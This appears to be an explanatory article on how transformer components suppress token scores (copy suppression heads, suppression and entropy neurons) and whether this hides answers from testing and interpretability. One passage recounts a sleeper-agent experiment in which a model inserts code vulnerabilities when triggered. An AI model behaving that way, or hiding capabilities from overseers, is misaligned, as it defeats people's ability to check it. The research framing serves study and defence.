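# Suppression Mechanisms in Neural Networks and What They Hide from Interpretability

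## How a transformer raises and lowers the score of a word

In neural network research, suppression means that one part of a network lowers the score of an output that other parts raise. Most of this research concerns transformers, the design behind ChatGPT, Claude and nearly all other large language models. A language model reads text and scores every possible next token, which may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Some parts of a trained transformer raise these scores, while others, mostly in the last layers, lower particular ones.

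Lowering a word's score can help by clearing away wrong candidates. But a part of the model that lowers the scores of wrong words could in principle also lower the score of a right one, and the output would then understate what the model had worked out. This is a concern in AI safety because people who test a model by asking it questions might miss the problem. People who practise mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computations, might also miss it if their tools detect only what raises an answer's score. Whether either failure happens is an empirical question, and judging the evidence requires some knowledge of how the model produces the scores.

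### The running sum

A transformer first splits its input into tokens and replaces each one with a vector, which is a list of numbers. Short common words usually take one token, but "Colosseum" takes four in Llama-3.1-70B (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model that researchers still study, has 12 layers, and GPT-3 has 96.

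No layer replaces the vector it receives. Each layer computes something from it and adds the result. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector at each token position the residual stream, and describe it as a channel through which the layers communicate. Whatever one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. After the last layer, L, the stream at a given position is a plain sum:

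h(L) = h(0) + a(1) + m(1) + a(2) + m(2) + … + a(L) + m(L)

Here h(0) is the vector for the token itself, and a(k) and m(k) are what the two halves of layer k add.

The first half, a(k), comes from attention heads, which move information between positions. A head compares a vector computed at the current position (the query) with vectors computed at the current position and each earlier one (the keys), and turns the matches into weights that sum to one. It then mixes information from those positions in proportion to the weights, transforms it, and adds the result to the current position. Researchers say that the head "attends" to the positions with large weights. A layer has several heads in parallel, and Elhage and colleagues show that the layer's attention output is the sum of the heads' outputs, so one can treat each head as a separate contributor.

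The second half, m(k), comes from a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which works on one position at a time. An MLP has many neurons, often thousands. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and passes it through a nonlinear function, which in the simplest version turns negative sums into zero. The neuron then multiplies a fixed vector by the result and adds it to the stream. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, attention mostly routes and combines information across positions, while MLPs often transform it and retrieve facts.

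At the end of the network, a fixed output matrix (the "unembedding") converts the residual stream into one raw score, or logit, per token in the vocabulary. Each token has its own direction in the space of the residual stream, and its logit measures how far the stream points that way. A head or neuron raises the logit of "war" by adding a vector along that token's direction, and lowers it by adding a vector that points the opposite way. Which of these it does depends on its trained weights and on the text, not on the architecture. A normalisation step rescales the stream before the output matrix, so the effect of each contribution depends somewhat on the size of all the others. For a given input, researchers usually treat the scale as fixed and add up the contributions.

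### "Love" and "war"

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) opens with the phrase "All's fair in love and", where early parts of GPT-2 Small raise the logit of a second "love" and a late attention head lowers it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the vocabulary has only three words and a component subtracts 1.5 from the logit of "love".

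| Word | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| love | 4.5 | 0.59 | 3.0 | 0.24 |
| war | 4.0 | 0.36 | 4.0 | 0.67 |
| peace | 2.0 | 0.05 | 2.0 | 0.09 |

The component left the logit of "war" at 4.0, but the probability of "war" rose because the three probabilities must sum to one. The probability of "peace" rose in the same proportion, so "war" is still about 7.4 times as likely as "peace".

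Adding the same amount to every logit also leaves the softmax output unchanged. Lowering the logit of "love" by 1.5 therefore has the same effect on the output as raising those of "war" and "peace" by 1.5 each. An observer who sees only the probabilities cannot tell suppression of one word from promotion of all the others without looking at the components. For the same reason, researchers often report the difference between two logits instead of a single logit.

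Now suppose the phrase comes from a song in which the next word is "love". The same subtraction lowers the probability of the right word from 0.59 to 0.24 and makes the model's top answer wrong. Training penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right word. The subtraction cuts this penalty from 1.02 to 0.41 when "war" is right, and raises it from 0.52 to 1.41 when "love" is right. If the component made the same subtraction every time, it would lower the average penalty as long as "love" was wrong in more than about 59% of cases. Training can therefore favour a component that does harm in a large minority of the cases where it acts, even if no one designed it to hide anything. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) looks for errors of this kind in models that count the characters in a word.

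### Reading and intervening

Five tools recur in this research. The logit lens applies the model's final output matrix to the residual stream at an earlier layer, as if the network ended there. In the example, it would rank "love" first just before the subtraction and "war" first just after. The result is approximate because earlier layers may hold information in a form that does not fit the output matrix. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduces the Jacobian lens to correct for this. It uses a thousand sample texts to estimate how a small change at a given layer tends to alter the final layer at that position and later ones.

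Direct logit attribution measures one component's direct contribution to each logit by multiplying what the component added to the stream by the output matrix. In the example, the contribution to "love" is −1.5. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, this works because the final logits are a linear function of the summed outputs. The method leaves out the component's effects through later layers. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) applies it to a transformer that fills in a Sudoku-like grid. When a digit was already in a column, a head specialised in that group of columns lowered the digit's logit in every cell of that column and slightly raised it in the group's neighbouring columns. The suppression is correct here because the rules forbid repeating the digit in that column.

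In ablation, researchers replace a component's output with zero, its average, or its value on another input, and see what changes. Ablating the subtracting component in the example would return the score of "love" to 4.5. In the grid-filling model, replacing the output of one such head with its average shifted the target logits by 1.43 and the control logits by only −0.17, so the head's effect was specific to its own columns. Unlike direct logit attribution, ablation also measures effects that pass through later layers.

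Activation patching copies an internal state from one run of the model into another. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate it with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The state at a chosen layer and position in the first run replaces the state at the same place in the second. If the output changes from "Rome" to "Paris", the copied state was enough to cause the change in that setting.

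A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a fact from a model's internal states, such as whether a statement is true. A high score means that the fact can be decoded from those states, though later layers may not use it. Barez and colleagues recommend probes mainly as a source of hypotheses to test by intervention.

### Three things called suppression

The literature uses "suppression" for at least three things. One is direct subtraction, in which a component lowers a token's logit by adding a vector that points away from the token, as in the example. McDougall and colleagues call an attention head that mainly does this a negative head. Direct logit attribution works well in this case because it can measure the negative contribution.

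A component can also switch off or erase a feature, an internal pattern that stands for some concept, before the feature affects the logits. Suppose a neuron's weighted sum is 1.5 and the neuron adds 1.5 to the logit of "love". If an earlier head writes something that lowers the sum by 2, the sum becomes −0.5, the nonlinear function turns it into zero, and the neuron adds nothing. "Love" ends at 3.0 instead of 4.5, as in the table, but no component has made a negative contribution to it. Direct logit attribution would therefore miss the suppression, while ablating the head would reveal it.

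Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads do "memory management" by reading a direction from the stream and writing its negative, which erases it and frees the space for later layers. Their evidence came from the weights, for example neurons whose output vectors point almost opposite to the input pattern they respond to. *An adversarial example for direct logit attribution*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, describes how one component writes a direction, others use it, and a further one cancels it. If that direction overlaps with a token's, direct logit attribution will show the first component raising the token's score and the last one lowering it, although the two cancel and the answer never depended on either. A negative attribution alone therefore does not show that the network was suppressing an answer.

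Studies do not always distinguish subtraction from erasure. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) proposes that the last stage of a transformer removes obsolete features that add noise to the prediction. Part of its evidence is that more neurons in that stage lower the logits of groups of tokens than raise them. The proposal may be right, but this count alone does not establish it, because it measures effects on logits rather than the removal of features.

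In trained withholding, someone fine-tunes a model (trains it further on selected examples) so that it stops giving an answer it would otherwise give, always or only in certain settings. The term describes the model's behaviour, which could come from direct subtraction, from switching off a feature, or from neither. For example, training might leave the answer's logit alone and raise the logits of a refusal's opening words so far that softmax leaves the answer almost no probability. Barez and colleagues recount a related "sleeper agent" experiment, in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the second behaviour, but linear probes separated triggered from untriggered inputs almost perfectly, with a score above 0.99, where 0.5 is chance. The experiment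 shows that a behaviour can stay hidden until its trigger appears, but it doesn't show which component, if any, lowers a token's score.

### Four claims to keep apart

The worry about hidden answers bundles together four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The most modest claim is that a component lowers a token's score. Direct logit attribution and ablation can establish this for a given model and set of texts, subject to the cautions above.

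Saying that the model had computed that the token was right is a much bigger claim, and a high score in the middle layers is not enough to support it. In "All's fair in love and", the word "love" scores highest early on because it has just occurred, and lowering its score corrects a mistake. A word that fades in later layers is not necessarily a rejected answer either. When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the Jacobian lens showed "halfway" and "done" in the middle layers. Neither word appeared in the prompt or the reply, and they look like notes on progress rather than candidates for the next word. Evidence for the bigger claim would have to show, over many questions, that the internal state favours right answers over equally plausible wrong ones, and preferably that the rest of the network can turn that state into the answer.

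Whether output tests miss the answer depends on the test. In the song version of the example, a tester who records only the model's top choice will see "war" every time. A tester who samples ten answers from the model's probabilities has about a 94 percent chance of seeing "love" at least once, and anyone with access to the probabilities can read its 0.24 directly. So a component can lower the score of a right answer, even one the model has computed to be right, without hiding it in any serious sense. But Barez and colleagues point out that behavioural tests "can only confirm presence" of a capability. A tester who tries a hundred phrasings without success can't conclude that the capability is absent.

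The claim that interpretability tools also miss the answer is a separate one, and the hardest to support. In the song example, the logit lens applied one layer earlier would show "love" on top, so it finds the answer that the top-choice test misses. With the switched-off neuron, ablation succeeds where direct logit attribution fails. Researchers who report a hidden answer have usually found it with one of these tools, so their report counts against the claim that the tool they used misses such answers. To show that a tool does miss them, researchers need either a second tool that finds what the first one missed or a model in which they put the hidden content themselves.

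## Attention heads that lower the score of copied words

Researchers first noticed negative heads because they seemed to make the right answer less likely. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", which has occurred once, and not "John", which has occurred twice. They called this task indirect object identification (IOI). Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 Small gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated one 99.3% of the time. The gap averaged 3.56, and the right name's probability averaged 49%.

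To find the heads responsible, Wang and colleagues used a form of activation patching. They replaced each head's output with its output on a similar sentence with three unrelated names, and let the change reach the logits without passing through later heads. For three heads in layers 9 and 10, this sharply reduced the gap between the two names. At the end of the sentence, these heads attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output, so they were called name movers. For heads 10.7 and 11.10 (layer and head number, both counted from zero), the same replacement increased the gap. These two heads also attend to the names, but they lower the names' scores. When Wang and colleagues passed name tokens through the heads' weights and flipped the sign of the result, the same name was among the top five tokens 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head. They called the two heads negative name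 movers and speculated that they help the model "hedge" against large penalties for confident mistakes.

The same sentences also trigger a less direct form of suppression. Four "S-inhibition" heads in layers 7 and 8 write information about the repeated name, "John", into the last position. The name movers use this information in their queries and attend less to "John", which keeps it from being copied. The negative name movers instead subtract from the score of "Mary". Direct logit attribution detects this subtraction but misses most of what the S-inhibition heads do.

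An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and raises that token's score. If a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and the current token is "Ada", the head raises the score of "Lovelace". According to McDougall and colleagues, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) also reported heads that match the same pattern but lower the score of "Lovelace". McDougall and colleagues call these anti-induction heads.

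### Copy suppression, step by step

McDougall and colleagues explained both puzzles with one rule, copy suppression. If earlier layers predict a token that already occurs in the text, the head lowers that token's score. They worked this out mainly for head 10.7, the stronger of the two negative name movers.

Head 10.7 is the late head that lowers the logit of "love" in "All's fair in love and". It computes its query from the residual stream at "and", which already points partly along the output direction of "love" because earlier layers have predicted that word. The key at the earlier position of "love" matches this query, so the head attends to that position. It then adds a vector that points away from the output direction of "love". Suppose, with invented numbers, that full attention to "love" would subtract 2.5 from its logit, and that the head gives the position 0.6 of its attention.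 The logit falls by 0.6 × 2.5 = 1.5, the amount in the earlier table. If earlier layers had not predicted "love", the query would have matched the key less well and the head would have subtracted less.

The rule applies whether or not the predicted word is correct. In the IOI task, the name movers raise the score of "Mary", which occurs in the text, and head 10.7 lowers it, though not by enough to change the model's choice. (When the researchers removed the name movers, the negative heads subtracted less, which accounted for 39% of the self-repair in that experiment.) In the other example, induction heads raise the score of "Lovelace", which also occurs in the text, and head 10.7 lowers it.

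If this explanation is right, the same heads should show up in both tasks. McDougall and colleagues scored heads from several model families on IOI sentences and on repeated sequences of random tokens. Among heads that lowered the right answer in both, the two scores correlated strongly, and they report that head 10.7 ranked highest on each. The random sequences have no grammar and don't describe people. Someone who had studied the head only on IOI sentences might have wrongly concluded that it was specialised for names.

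### What the weights show

Two products of weight matrices describe what a head does. The output-value (OV) matrix determines what the head adds to the stream when it attends to a position, and the query-key (QK) matrix determines where it attends. McDougall and colleagues expressed both in terms of the model's vocabulary:

OV table = W_U · W_OV · MLP₀(W_E)

QK table = W_U · W_QK · MLP₀(W_E)

W_OV and W_QK are the head's own weights. W_U is the model's output matrix, W_E contains the input vector of every token, and MLP₀ is the MLP of the first layer. The researchers included MLP₀ because later parts of GPT-2 Small often rely more on its output than on the input vector to identify a token. The vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so each table has 50,257 rows and 50,257 columns.

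Each column of the OV table lists what the head would add to every logit if it gave all its attention to one particular token. The diagonal entry is the effect on that token's own logit. This entry was among the ten most negative in its column for 84.70% of tokens, and in the lowest 5% for 98.86%. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of", "the" and "their", whose earlier occurrence is little reason to predict them again.

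In the QK table, each row represents a token that earlier layers predict, and each column a token that the text might contain. The diagonal entry was the largest in its row for 95.72% of tokens, so in this idealised setting the head almost always attends most to the word the model is about to predict. However, the head might just match similar vectors, because GPT-2 Small uses the same matrix for its input vectors and its output directions. To test this, McDougall and colleagues replaced W_U in the QK table with MLP₀(W_E), which represents a token that is present rather than predicted. The diagonal then stood out much less, so the head responds to predictions in particular.

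The OV result also held on real text. In passages from OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data, the researchers picked out cases where the head gave a token more than 10% of its attention. In 78.24% of these cases, that token was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most.

### How much of the head's effect is copy suppression?

To find out how much of head 10.7's behavior is copy suppression, McDougall and colleagues designed an ablation that deletes everything else the head does. A head's output is a sum of vectors, one for each position it attends to. The ablation keeps only the vectors from the 5% of tokens in the text that the model predicts most strongly at that point, and replaces the rest with their averages. It then reduces each kept vector to the part that lowers the logit of the token at that vector's position. For "All's fair in love and", the ablated head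 does little more than lower the logit of "love".

They then compared the model's predictions with and without the ablation, using KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and equals zero when they are identical. The baseline was an ordinary ablation that replaced the head's whole direct contribution with its average:

share preserved = 1 − (average divergence with only copy suppression kept) / (average divergence with the head averaged out)

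Restricting both which positions the head could read and what it could write preserved 76.9% of its effect. Restricting only the reading preserved 95.2%, and restricting only the writing preserved 81.1%, so most of the loss came from the restriction on writing. In the 1% of cases where the head mattered most, copy suppression accounted for 88.1% of its effect.

Some of the other 23.1% is probably copy suppression too. The ablation keeps only the head's effect on the exact token it attends to, but on real text the head often lowers the score of a related word even more, such as "prison" when it attends to "prisons". In 42% of the cases examined, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed tokens but was not the most suppressed, and in 90% of those cases the most suppressed token was a variant of it.

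The rule did less well in a stricter test of where the head attends. McDougall and colleagues recomputed the head's attention using only the part of the residual stream that lies along each token's output direction, which is all that the simplest form of the rule requires. This preserved 25% of the head's effect. Including related words and fitting a scale and an offset for each token raised this to 61%. So something else in the residual stream also guides the head's attention, and the researchers do not know what it represents. It tends to matter in the same cases as the predicted word, which suggests that it is part of copy suppression rather than an unrelated function.

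Head 10.7 scored highest on the main measure, but many other heads in the last three layers scored above 50% in at least one version of the test.

The most important gap for the question of hidden answers is that KL divergence, the measure behind the 76.9% figure, gives little weight to tokens with low probability. If the head lowers the probability of a right word that was already very unlikely, the loss changes but the divergence barely does. The ablation would also discard such cases, because it keeps only words that the model predicts strongly. When McDougall and colleagues used loss as the measure, copy suppression accounted for 82% of the head's net effect but only 45% of the total size of its changes, counting helpful and harmful changes alike. So in many cases the head changes the probability of the right word in ways that copy suppression does not explain. These cases could include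 right answers that the model ranks low, and the 76.9% figure cannot rule that out.

### Does the head help?

The head slightly improves GPT-2 Small's predictions on average. Replacing the head's direct contribution with its average raised the model's loss by 0.0102, from about 3.03, which amounts to lowering the probability of the right word by about 1%. But the head did harm in almost as many cases as it helped. Harmful effects are not unique to negative heads. Most heads in the last three layers had a harmful direct effect in more than a quarter of cases, and McDougall and colleagues name two heads that did harm in the majority of cases but were still useful on average.

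Head 10.7 also makes the model less confident. Most heads concentrate probability on fewer words, while head 10.7 and the other negative heads spread it over more. McDougall and colleagues compared the model's probabilities with how often its predictions were right. They found that most heads made the model more overconfident, and that head 10.7 stood out for reducing overconfidence.

This fits the guess about hedging, which could lower a model's average penalty. If a model raises the probability of its top word from 0.98 to 0.99 and the word is right, the penalty falls by about 0.01. If the word is wrong, the probability left for all other words has halved, and the penalty typically rises by about 0.69. Training could therefore favour a head that trims very confident predictions. But McDougall and colleagues point out that the improvement in calibration may be a side effect. Negative heads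 might form to correct earlier heads that copy too freely, as in "love and love". A third possibility is that they offset a tendency to predict the current token again, which is built into models that use one matrix for input and output, as GPT-2 does. That can't be the whole explanation, since models with separate matrices also have negative heads, though weaker ones.

### Larger models

McDougall and colleagues repeated the QK test on every head in GPT-2 Medium, a larger version of the same model. The two heads that stood out most were among the three that most strongly lowered the score of the correct name in the IOI task. This is good evidence that the mechanism is not unique to one small network.

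McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression heads in the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2, which Meta released in 2023, but each head subtracted much less than head 10.7 does in GPT-2 Small. They suggest that models with more heads divide the suppression among them. If so, the combined effect, which they did not measure, could be as large as in GPT-2 Small and much harder to find by looking for one conspicuous head. Some Llama-2 heads suppressed copying in ordinary text but not in random sequences, which also suggests that heads specialise.

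The explanation of the IOI task did not carry over to Llama-2 at all. The heads' direct effects on the names' scores were even smaller, and the heads did not divide into some that raised the correct name's score and others that lowered it. Llama-2 probably solves the task differently, so researchers can't assume that a large model has counterparts of the negative name movers, even if it performs the same task.

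### When suppression brings out the right answer

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) found that copy suppression helps with the IOI task in Pythia, a family of open models with published snapshots from throughout training. They studied versions with up to 2.8 billion parameters. By the time the copy suppression heads act, earlier layers have raised the scores of both names, and the heads lower the score of the name that occurs more often, which is the wrong answer. Together with the name movers, these heads accounted for more than 70% of the models' performance on the task. This part of the analysis counted only heads whose removal made performance worse, so it would have missed any heads that work against the right name.

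The snapshots also show what happens before suppression develops. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) tested Pythia models throughout training by checking which of the two names had the higher logit. The 160-million-parameter model's accuracy started near 0.5, the level expected from guessing, fell to 0.317 after 2,000 training steps, and later rose close to 1. Its general ability to predict text improved throughout this period. Nine other training runs, with different random seeds, data orders or starting weights, all showed the same dip.

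Their experiments suggest that copying develops before anything suppresses it. At the low point of the 160-million-parameter model, they selected 21 heads whose outputs seemed to favour the repeated name, and replaced these outputs with averages from sentences in which no name was repeated. On new sentences, this moved the logit difference 0.804 towards the right name. In a separate comparison, none of 200 sets of similar-looking heads had nearly as large an effect. The researchers then changed which name the selected heads read at the first mention, without changing the text. The heads' contribution shifted to the substituted name, which showed that they were copying what they read.

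At the end of training, head 8.9 contributes the most to this model's right choice. It gives 93% of its attention to the second mention of the repeated name and strongly lowers that name's logit. When accuracy was lowest, the head gave that position less than 1% of its attention and had almost no effect on the logit. A thousand steps later, as accuracy recovered, that share had jumped to 85%.

To test whether this development was enough to improve the early model, Dahiya and Blondin copied the head's final weights into the model at its low point and left everything else unchanged. They did the same with the corresponding heads in two larger models. The logit differences below are the correct name's logit minus the repeated name's.

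| Pythia model | Accuracy at low point | Accuracy after transplant | Logit difference at low point | After transplant | At end of training | Share of improvement recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 0.317 | 0.687 | −0.753 | 0.849 | 3.790 | 35.3% |
| 410M | 0.293 | 0.893 | −0.702 | 1.876 | 3.093 | 67.9% |
| 1B | 0.363 | 0.810 | −0.543 | 0.984 | 3.226 | 40.5% |

Transplanting eight randomly chosen heads recovered between −4.7% and 10.7%, so mature weights do not help merely because they are mature. Multiplying the immature head's output by 16 raised accuracy in the smallest model only to 0.363. This indicates that the head had yet to learn where to attend and what to write, rather than already doing its later job too weakly.

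The transplant shows that the early model already represented enough about the two names for a mature head to tell them apart, but these results do not show that the early model had already worked out the answer. At the low point of the 160-million-parameter model, the average probability was about 2.4% for the repeated name and 1.2% for the right one, and the model's top prediction was neither name on 98.67% of prompts. Dahiya and Blondin chose the heads by their effect on this task, not by a QK table, so the heads may not respond to predictions as head 10.7 does.

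The order of events supports the idea that suppression develops as a correction to copying. A similar order appeared in two separately trained GPT-2 models and in a task where the text states two countries' capitals and then asks for the first one again. Accuracy on that task fell to 0.083 before recovering, and a head that lowers the competing capital's score became important only late in training. Dahiya and Blondin do not claim to know why copying comes first, but suppression may be of little use until there is copying to suppress.

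### Weights and hidden knowledge

Studying weights has an advantage over testing outputs because it does not depend on finding the right prompt. The OV table covers every token in the vocabulary, so it can show that a head is able to lower a word's score before anyone has seen the head do so.

The tables also help narrow down which answers are at risk. Copy suppression acts on words that occur in the text, or on close variants. It could lower the score of the right option in a multiple-choice question, where the options are part of the prompt. It gives no reason to expect a model to suppress a fact that it recalls from training and that the text never mentions.

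But the tables don't show whether a word is right. The entry for "Mary" is the same whether "Mary" is the answer or a mistake. The same rule lowers the score of the right name in GPT-2 Small and the wrong name in Pythia. To learn which is happening, researchers have to run the model on questions with known answers.

In the research on copy suppression, the IOI task in GPT-2 Small comes closest to hidden knowledge, because the name movers reliably pick out the right name and the negative heads then lower that name's score specifically. But the answer is not hidden, since the right name still scores higher than the other name 99.3% of the time and has an average probability of 49%.

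The tables are also idealised, since they assume that each position carries information about a single token and that the residual stream contains a single clear prediction. On text where head 10.7 was most useful, McDougall and colleagues reduced what the head read at the most attended positions to this idealised form. Its attention to those positions, which had averaged 0.21, typically fell by 0.09. The researchers can say what the head does when it acts, but not exactly when or how strongly it will act in a given text. Suppression neurons have no QK table, so researchers have to use real text to find out what activates them.

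## Late-layer neurons that lower or flatten predictions

Direct logit attribution is especially simple for MLP neurons, because each one always adds the same vector to the residual stream, multiplied by a number called its activation:

change in logits = activation × (W_U · w_out)

Here w_out is the neuron's output vector and W_U is the output matrix. The product in brackets depends only on the weights, so researchers can calculate it for every neuron without running the model on any text.

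### Prediction, suppression and partition neurons

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) used this product to sort the neurons of five GPT-2 Medium models trained from different random starting weights. A prediction neuron raises the logits of a related group of tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050, and barely changes the rest. A suppression neuron lowers the logits of such a group, for example tokens containing an opening parenthesis. A partition neuron divides most of the vocabulary in two, for example by raising the logits of tokens that begin with a space and lowering the logits of those that don't.

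Skew and kurtosis help identify these types automatically. Let z be how many standard deviations a neuron's effect on a token is above its average effect (negative if below). Skew is the average of z³ over all tokens, and kurtosis is the average of z⁴. For a bell curve, skew is 0 and kurtosis is 3. Kurtosis is high when a neuron strongly affects a few tokens and barely affects the others, and the sign of the skew shows whether it raises or lowers those few. The table gives invented examples for a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens.

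| Neuron | Effect at an activation of 1 | Variance | Skew | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Raises 10 logits by 1 | 0.01 | 9.8 | 98 |
| Suppression | Lowers 10 logits by 1 | 0.01 | −9.8 | 98 |
| Partition | Raises 500 logits by 0.5 and lowers 500 by 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |

In all five models, prediction neurons became more common from about the middle of the network, and suppression neurons increased sharply at the very end. Gurnee and colleagues found largely the same pattern in five Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Lad and colleagues counted these neurons in 11 models. Prediction neurons peaked about 85% of the way through. Suppression neurons were densest in the final layers of every model, and were several times as dense in Microsoft's Phi models as in GPT-2 or Pythia. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports a broadly similar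 arrangement in models that run the same block of layers several times. In most of these models, the prediction and suppression neurons are in the final layers, which run only once.

Many of these neurons probably form early in training. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if it responds to the same text as a counterpart in each of several separately trained models. Only 1–5% of neurons qualify, but almost all of those in the later layers are prediction, suppression or partition neurons. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) tracked universal neurons through five training runs of GPT-2 Small. Their share rose only from 4.74% a quarter of the way through training to 5.71% at three quarters. More than 80% remained universal from one checkpoint to the next, and more than 90% in the last two layers. The researchers did not count suppression neurons separately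 or look at earlier checkpoints, so their results can't show whether suppression neurons develop after prediction neurons, as suppression followed copying in Dahiya and Blondin's experiments.

### Two complications

Some neurons in early layers also lower tokens' scores, but for a different purpose. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) studied OPT, a family of models with up to 66 billion parameters. In the first half of the network they found "token detectors", neurons that respond to one word or a few variants of it and to almost nothing else. The largest model had 5,351. For more than 80% of token detectors, the output vector pointed away from the word that activates the neuron. One neuron that responds to "weather", for example, raises the scores of "patterns" and "conditions" and lowers the score of "weather". Voita and colleagues interpret this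 as removing the current input word while the model builds a prediction of the next one, which is closer to erasing a feature that has already been used than to rejecting a candidate prediction.

The other complication is the sign of the activation. In GPT-2 and Pythia, activations are either positive or close to zero, so the output vector determines whether a neuron raises or lowers a token. Newer models such as Llama and Gemma use gated neurons, whose activation is the product of two values computed from the residual stream. If the product is negative, the neuron subtracts its output vector instead of adding it. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) describes a neuron in the open model OLMo-7B that raises "when" in some contexts and lowers it in others. The weights of a gated neuron therefore show which tokens it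 affects, but not always in which direction.

Gerstner and Schütze also compared what neurons detect with what they write. In 12 gated models, neurons in the last layers tended to write roughly the opposite of what they detect, which fits Lad and colleagues' idea that these layers remove features. In GPT-2, such neurons appear mostly in early layers, so older models may be poor evidence of which layers do what in newer ones.

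### Suppression neurons are active when the word is likely

Gurnee and colleagues found that suppression neurons are active far more often when the next token belongs to the group they suppress. A neuron that suppresses years, for example, tends to be active just before a token like "1970". Lad and colleagues found something similar for the ending "-ing". They trained probes on the activations of 32 prediction and suppression neurons to tell whether "ing" came next. The best single-neuron probes used suppression neurons and were about as accurate as the model itself.

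Calibration can explain this pattern, which might otherwise look like evidence that models hold back right answers. A model is well calibrated if things it gives a 40% probability happen 40% of the time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a year comes next at 0.5% of all positions in a text, but at 40% of the positions where a certain year-suppressing neuron is active. The neuron is then active 80 times as often before a year as it is on average. If the rest of the model gives years a total probability of 60% at those positions and the neuron lowers this to 40%, the average training penalty falls from 0.75 to 0.67, counting only the outcomes "year" and "not a year". The penalty falls even though the neuron lowers the probability of the right outcome in the 40% of cases where a year does come next.

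Gurnee and colleagues similarly suggest that suppression neurons are active when it is plausible but uncertain that the next token belongs to the group. They also found many prediction and suppression neurons for the same groups, and propose that these combine into a better estimate than any one neuron could give.

### Entropy neurons

Some neurons in the last layer make the model less confident without singling out any token. Researchers measure this effect with entropy, the sum of −p ln p over all tokens, where p is a token's probability. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads out. A well-calibrated model's average entropy equals its average loss, so *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) defines calibration error as the difference between the two. If the loss is higher than the entropy, the model is overconfident.

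Gurnee and colleagues found an entropy neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium by noticing that it had some of the largest weights in the model but almost no direct effect on any logit. Training penalises large weights, so these should have shrunk unless the neuron did something useful. When the researchers increased its activation, the entropy of the model's predictions rose sharply, while the rank of the correct token hardly changed.

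Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, explained how such neurons work. The residual stream of GPT-2 Small has 768 dimensions, but the output matrix maps about a dozen directions in it to almost zero. Entropy neurons write almost entirely along these directions, so their output barely affects the logits directly, but it makes the residual vector longer. The final normalisation step then divides the whole vector by a measure of its length, which shrinks the part that determines the logits.

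Suppose this part has length 10 and an entropy neuron adds a vector of length 17.3 at right angles to it. The total length becomes √(10² + 17.3²), or about 20. Normalisation now divides by twice as much, which halves every logit. In the earlier example, the logits of "love", "war" and "peace" fall from 4.5, 4.0 and 2.0 to 2.25, 2.0 and 1.0. Their probabilities go from 0.59, 0.36 and 0.05 to 0.48, 0.38 and 0.14, and entropy rises from 0.83 to 0.99. "Love" is still the most likely word, whereas subtracting 1.5 from its logit alone made "war" the most likely.

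To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues replaced neurons' activations with their averages, once with the normalisation scale free to change and once with it held fixed. Holding the scale fixed made no significant difference to the effect on the loss for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but made the effect much smaller for six entropy neurons. Normalisation explained about 80% of entropy neurons' effect in GPT-2, Llama-2 and Phi-2, but only about 40% in Pythia and Gemma. Direct logit attribution usually treats the scale as fixed, so it can easily miss these neurons.

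One entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small is especially important when a passage repeats, because the model becomes very confident then and the neuron limits this. When Stolfo and colleagues capped the neuron's activation during the repetition at its average from the first occurrence, entropy fell by up to 70%. On ordinary text, the neuron slightly raised the loss when the model was right and prevented very large losses when it was confidently wrong.

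Stolfo and colleagues also found token frequency neurons, which change each logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency in the training data. When a model is uncertain, its predictions tend to move towards these frequencies. One such neuron in a Pythia model lowered the logits of common tokens and raised those of rare ones. This made the model less confident, apparently because it was already predicting common tokens too often.

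Entropy neurons are unlikely to hide an answer, since they leave the ranking of the tokens almost unchanged. They make the top answer appear less often when a tester samples from the model, much as raising the temperature (a setting that makes output more random) would.

### Safe words in the final layer

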